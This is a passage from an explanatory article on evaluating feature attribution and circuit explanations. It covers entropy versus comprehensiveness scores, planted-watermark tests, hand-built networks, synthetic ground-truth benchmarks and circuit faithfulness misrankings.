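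The gap in scores between BERT and RoBERTa may mean that the attributions describe this RoBERTa model less accurately, which would be an important finding. But the gap could also arise if RoBERTa combines words the way the AND model does, or reacts more strongly to mask tokens. Even if the attributions are less accurate, that would only show that these methods suit this particular network less well. It would not show that RoBERTa is an inherently less explainable architecture, and a future method might explain RoBERTa better than it explains BERT.

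### The case for comparing architectures

It can still be reasonable to prefer models that are easier to explain. Suppose a bank's rejection notice has room for two reasons, and its scoring model is one of the two linear models above. The top two features account for 0.7 of the output in the first model and 0.9 in the second, so an applicant who receives two reasons learns more about the second model's decision. Raw comprehensiveness reflects this real advantage of the second model.

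However, the advantage comes from how concentrated the model's reliance is, which one can measure separately. Edin and colleagues recommend using entropy, which is low when a few features receive most of the total attribution and high when many share it. The correct attributions for the two linear models have entropies of 1.28 and 0.80. Pereira and colleagues also report entropy separately from faithfulness, and found that it had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features in a dataset. Some of that correlation arises because the highest possible entropy increases with the number of features, from 1.39 with 4 features to 7.48 with 1,776, the most in any of their datasets.

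The two measurements should also be kept separate because relying on a few features is not always desirable. A newsgroup classifier that relied entirely on the word "Posting" would have an excellent comprehensiveness score but be useless on other texts. Optimising the raw score might produce more models like it.

The strongest reason to compare architectures is that attribution methods may really be more accurate for some of them. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tries to measure this directly with a score designed for comparing image models. This "in-domain single-deletion score" deletes one part of the image at a time and is meant to avoid off-distribution inputs. Across 23 attribution methods, models with built-in explanations did better than standard models "by a large margin". Some design choices improved the results for many methods, though there was a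 trade-off with accuracy.

Scores based on single deletions avoid one of the problems with AOPC. If a score measures only whether larger attributions go with larger effects of single deletions, correct attributions for both linear models get a perfect score, however concentrated the weights are. But such a score doesn't work for the OR model, where deleting any one feature leaves the output unchanged.

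Edin and colleagues make a related point about sensitivity-n, a metric that requires the attributions of a set of features to add up to the effect of removing that set. If a model outputs 1 when either of two features is present, removing both lowers the output by 1, but removing only one changes nothing. The two attributions must then add up to 1 while each is 0, which is impossible. Counting how many removals it takes to change the decision does not solve the problem either. If the threshold is an output of 0.5, the second linear model changes its decision after one removal and the first after two. A result like the vision benchmark's therefore still depends partly on how the models combine their features, though it is much better evidence than a comparison of raw AOPC scores.

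Designers can also train a model to cope with missing features, so that removal tests are more meaningful. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* calls such a model "inherently faithfulness measurable" and sensibly recommends securing a sound measurement before looking for good explanations. Every attribution of such a model could still be poor, but the tests would be better at revealing it.

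*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes the design approach much further with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The paper divides faithfulness into two conditions. *Agreement* requires an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, within a set tolerance. *Validity* requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Steerling-8B is trained from the start to fill in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input.

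The model also passes its internal representation through a layer that splits it into a sum of human-readable concepts, other learned concepts and a remainder, so each part's contribution to an output logit can be calculated exactly. The model's developers, Guide Labs, report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If that holds up, it considerably weakens the usual objection that interpretable models must perform much worse.

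These are good reasons to build such a model, but the exactness applies to the concepts, not to the input words. The paper defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces that word, but it computes the scores using integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, which can give different results. Training also masks each word completely or not at all, so the model has not seen the intermediate points that integrated gradients uses. Masked training therefore supports the validity condition when an evaluator masks whole words, but the agreement condition for input attributions still has to be tested. The interpretability metrics that Guide Labs tracked as the models grew do not test it, because they concern the concepts.

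## Tests on models built to rely on known features

Researchers can also test an attribution method by building a model to rely on features they choose, running the method on it, and checking whether the high scores fall on those features. Proving that the model actually relies on them is difficult.

### Forcing a network to use a watermark

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect cancer on X-rays, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps its images with the time. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the network could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp and ignore the tissue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested whether common attribution methods would reveal this.

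Stamping a mark on every positive image is not enough, because the network might still look only at the tissue. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original image a worse guide to the label before they plant the mark:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5 the new labels are coin tosses, so nothing in the original image predicts them.
2. Stamp a watermark on the images whose *new* label is positive, and leave the others alone.
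3. Train an ordinary network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on fresh images altered in the same way.

A network that does not use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.8, the limit is 80%. A network that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the watermark, because luck is not a plausible explanation. With r = 0.5 and 200 test images, a network that does not use the watermark has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% right, and less than one chance in 10⁴³ of getting at least 95% right.

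The evaluator also has to decide where a correct attribution should point, since a network can use the *absence* of a mark. Suppose positive images have a mark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can classify them using only the top edge, in which case the correct attribution for a negative image highlights the empty strip there. An evaluator who expected it to highlight the bottom mark would wrongly reject it. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution anywhere that any version of the planted feature could have changed the image, an area they call the joint effective region. They measure the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls inside this region. With r = 0.5, they expect a share close to 100%.

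Earlier tests with planted features did not ensure that the model relied on those features. Adebayo and colleagues pasted dogs and birds onto backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that dataset and found that it could classify accurately from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both, so it was unclear which of these a correct attribution should highlight.

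### Results for saliency maps, attention and rationales

For images, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, with r = 0.5. Each network had one of five planted features: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. The researchers applied five attribution methods to the networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, about 70% of the total.

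None of the methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The results depended heavily on the type of feature, and the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. LIME, for instance, can easily hide an existing mark but can't easily add a missing one.

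A network must rely more on the planted feature as its accuracy rises during training, so attribution in the region containing that feature should rise too. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this increase consistently. SHAP also found obvious watermarks more easily than faint ones, though people most need help with the faint ones.

For text, they assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In two further datasets, only the articles in one half of each review revealed the label. The articles in the other half were decoys, all changed to a single word chosen at random. Every network exceeded 97% accuracy. The table gives averages over 11 training runs:

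| Articles that reveal the label | Their share of the words | Their share of attention | Decoys' share of the words | Decoys' share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% | – | – |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 12.6% |

Attention weights were barely higher on the words that determined the label than on other words, and in the last dataset they were about as high on the decoys. They also varied greatly between runs. One network in the second row put all its attention on the right articles, but this did not happen again when the researchers repeated the training. The weights may still have been sensible, since they apply to representations that mix neighbouring words, but a reader who took them as a list of important words would have been badly misled.

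Rationale models, which select some words and classify the text from those alone, did much better. When all the articles revealed the label, the models selected them almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of every review. When some articles were decoys, the models still selected almost only articles. However, the ones trained by reinforcement learning often missed informative articles and selected decoys, which would suggest that the decoys had influenced the classification.

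### What high accuracy proves

High accuracy in this design proves that the network uses something in the planted region, but not that it uses all of it. Every article in the first beer dataset reveals the label, so a network could use one article and ignore the rest. An attribution that highlighted only that article would then be correct.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can ignore informative features. Their network, trained on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. They list the procedure of Zhou and colleagues among the designs that do not guarantee that the network uses the intended features. This criticism is fair if the whole region is treated as used, but the altered labels do guarantee that the network uses some of it.

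High accuracy also does not prove that the network uses only the altered region. Zhou and colleagues write that features outside the region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance". This seems right for a watermark, which is recognisable by itself, but not for a darkened centre. The centre may be dark because the whole scene is dark, so a good network should compare it with the edge. Suppose the edge has brightness s, and the centre has brightness s − 0.2 in positive images and s in negative ones. Subtracting the centre from the edge then gives the label exactly. The edge is a suppressor variable, like the weight of the empty jar, and a correct attribution could assign it half of the total.

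Even with a watermark, accuracy only measures whether the network's predictions are correct. A network might raise or lower the gap between the logits by 6 depending on the watermark, and by 1 depending on the bird's beak. The beak would never change a prediction, but it should receive a seventh of the attribution. The 69% for SHAP, an average over several types of planted feature, may therefore understate how well SHAP described these networks. The low scores for attention are harder to explain this way, since an article alone reveals the label.

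The same problem affects tests of graph neural networks, which classify graphs of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the people in a social network. A popular benchmark attaches small "houses", each made of a square with a triangular roof, to a larger graph and treats the house as the correct explanation. But *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. If a model has learned to recognise only the roof, as it may have, the benchmark gives a lower score to an attribution that correctly highlights the roof.

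In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, Faber and colleagues argue that comparing explanations of graph networks to ground truth can be wrong, because several patterns can yield the correct labels and a trained network may have captured only one of them, or one the designer never thought of. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, also warns that it is not always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth.

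*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes one remedy, which is to search for the most compact pattern that accounts for a particular network's predictions. This takes the network itself into account, but it assumes that the network uses the simplest pattern that works, which need not be true.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues set every weight in the network by hand instead of training it, so they know what it computes. The task is to identify the most common colour among several patches on a dark grey background. The network detects each colour and counts its pixels, and the counts are the logits.

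The network detects a colour by checking its red, green and blue values separately. Each check gives 1 if the value matches exactly and 0 for any other whole number. The network then adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative number with zero, so only a pixel that matches on all three gets a 1. Every patch pixel affects the output, because pixels of the winning colour raise that colour's probability and pixels of the other colours lower it.

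Each method had its own weakness in this test:

- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the probability with those that lowered it.
- LIME's results depended on the algorithm that divided the image into segments.
- Integrated gradients became much more precise when the baseline changed from black to the true background colour, although the two look almost the same.
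- Grad-CAM found the pixels that supported the verdict but not those that counted against it.

The researchers also used the network to test removal metrics. They ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, and compared this with the ranking that each metric gave. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it was not designed for. The other responds erratically to such colours, as trained networks may do when they see a strange input. These are the rank correlations with the true ranking:

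| Metric | Network that ignores strange colours | Network that responds erratically |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add the top-scored pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove the top-scored pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (remove random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This evidence about removal tests is unusually direct because it compares their results with an answer obtained another way. All three metrics gave some information about which methods were better, and all three became less reliable when strange inputs disturbed the network. But the correlations were well below 1 even without that disturbance. Part of the shortfall may come from the standard of comparison, which includes only the pixels that support the output and weights them equally.

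The main weakness of this approach is that training would not produce such a network. Each colour check is a spike centred on one exact value, and a gradient method measures the slope at the tip of the spike, where the slope is undefined. A method could therefore fail the test because of a peculiarity that trained networks rarely have.

### Measuring importance on a trained model

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish ground truth about the data-generating process from ground truth about the model, and aim to obtain ground truth about the model. They train a network in the usual way on artificial data from which they can cleanly remove individual parts. They define a part's importance as the change in the network's output when they remove that part. For example, a bird's beak has zero importance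 if the network ignores it, even if the designer intended it to matter.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started with FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for a model trained on them. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then turned each silhouette's outline into a time series by recording its distance from the centre. They also built a table with three features, each with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. In this table, removing a feature means lowering its value by one step of 0.01.

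They compared nine methods using several measures. One is the overlap between the method's scores and the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

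KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, and RISE averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked inputs. No method did well on all the kinds of data. On silhouettes, the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers compared the scores with the truth. LIME had the lowest overlap, but it did best, with a score of 0.932, on a measure of how well a method separates important places from random ones. Gradients scored 0.500 on that measure, no better than chance.

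The near-perfect result for gradients on the table is much less impressive than it looks, because the method and the benchmark's "truth" are almost the same calculation. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, and the benchmark defines importance as the effect of a change of 0.01.

That definition can also give odd answers. The labels in the table depend on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

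0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5. The first feature then contributes 0.5 to the sum and the second about 0.18. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by one step barely changes the sum, while lowering x₂ by one step changes it about 45 times as much. If the network's output follows the sum, the benchmark will treat x₂ as far more important than x₁. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would rank x₁ above x₂ and therefore score worse on the benchmark.

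The bird tests have a milder version of the same problem. They remove one part at a time, which is cleaner than the usual removal test. However, if either the beak or the tail alone is enough for the prediction, as in the OR model, both get a "true" importance of zero. The framework shows that the model responds to a part, but it still defines importance as the effect of removing that part.

The designs therefore guarantee different things:

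| Design | Evidence that the model uses the feature | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Houses attached to graphs | None beyond correct predictions | Whether the network uses the whole house, part of it or something else |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy that would be impossible without it | Which part of the region the network uses, and what it uses outside |
| Zhang and colleagues | The designers set every weight | Whether trained networks behave similarly |
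| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | The output changes when the part is removed | How to credit features that work together or replace each other |

### Known circuits inside a model

The same approach can test explanations of a model's internal workings. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. Researchers test a circuit much as they test a rationale for sufficiency. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and check whether the output stays the same.

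Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits. They used ten small semi-synthetic models, each with a specified circuit, and four tasks on pretrained language models for which earlier researchers had proposed circuits. In one task, the model completes a sentence about a span of years with a later year. They replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, average signals or zeros. The score measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the intact model's.

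The standard of comparison was how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on 100 new prompts, always using signals from other prompts as replacements. A "misranking" is a case where the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts. All comparisons were between circuits of the same size.

The first test compared the known circuits with versions altered slightly or heavily by swapping some components for others. The score misranked circuits on all fourteen tasks. In one semi-synthetic model, with zeros as replacements, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. The higher-ranked circuit was worse by 61 percentage points on average.

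They then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found. These are the shares of pairs that the score misranked:

| Replacement signals | Semi-synthetic models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The top row is the fairest test because the score and the standard of comparison replace signals in the same way. In the other rows, they replace signals differently, which may partly explain a disagreement. For pretrained models, the misranking rate in the fairest test ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% depending on the search method. But the preferred circuits were worse by only about one or two percentage points on average, which on 100 prompts could often be chance. Some mistakes were serious in the experiment with altered circuits, where 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on pretrained models with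 signals from other prompts led to a loss of at least five percentage points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement signals, which make the circuit work in conditions unlike those in the intact model. To check this, they took 100 clear misrankings and restored some of the original signals around the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. The result supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals in each case and needed only one to work. Running the same search on correct rankings would show how often it overturns those too.

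They also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses. So "better" means better at matching behaviour, even in models whose mechanism is known. The reference is even weaker in pretrained models. The published circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced only 34% of the model's answers, so it can hardly serve as the correct circuit for that task.

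### From constructed models to natural ones

If a method fails to find a planted feature, that is strong evidence against relying on it without further checks. With r = 0.5, the planted feature is the only thing in the image that predicts the label, so it should be easy to find. A method that misses it can miss a feature that a network demonstrably uses, so if its map for a medical network doesn't highlight timestamps, that doesn't prove the network ignores them. The method may still work on some natural models, because the failure may come from a setting, such as the black baseline for integrated gradients, or from an oddity of the constructed network.

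Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that finds one dominant watermark may not work on a natural model, which usually combines many overlapping features, none of which determines the output alone. The evaluator also knows where the planted feature is. Once someone has marked the region, it is easy to calculate that 69% of an attribution falls inside it, but a doctor who has never heard of the artefact has to notice it on the attribution map.

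The results above also give little reason to expect a method's performance to carry over from one setting to another. SHAP did better with watermarks than with other planted features, and RISE had the best overlap on time series but not on silhouettes. Geng and colleagues found misrankings about twice as often in pretrained models as in semi-synthetic ones when the replacements came from other prompts. The tasks and circuits also differed, so this does not prove that natural models are harder, but an estimate of the misranking rate based on the semi-synthetic models would have been too low for the pretrained ones. However, Zhang and colleagues saw DeepSHAP give opposite signs to similar neighbouring pixels in real photographs, as it had in their artificial images. This suggests that the flaw carries over, though nobody knows the correct signs for the photographs.

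Planted features are probably most useful in the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend. Before analysing the real model, developers train other models that are guaranteed to use certain known features, and check that the explanation method highlights those features. The hospital could do this with its own X-rays, its own type of network and the kind of timestamp it worries about.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that its real network relies on a timestamp. In the dry run, the method highlights the planted timestamp in 19 of 20 networks that use it, and never in networks that don't. If the map for the real network then does not highlight the timestamp, the chance that the network relies on one falls to about 2%. If the method had highlighted the timestamp in only 8 of the 20 networks, the chance would fall to about 20%.

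Both figures assume that the method is as good at finding timestamps in the real network, where they compete with signs of disease, as it is in the dry run. The hospital can make the dry run more realistic by raising r, so that the tissue also predicts the label, but this weakens the guarantee. With r = 0.9, a network that is right 97% of the time must still be using the timestamp on some images, but we can no longer infer from its accuracy how much of the attribution belongs there. With r = 1, the labels are the real ones, and high accuracy does not prove that the network uses the timestamp at all.
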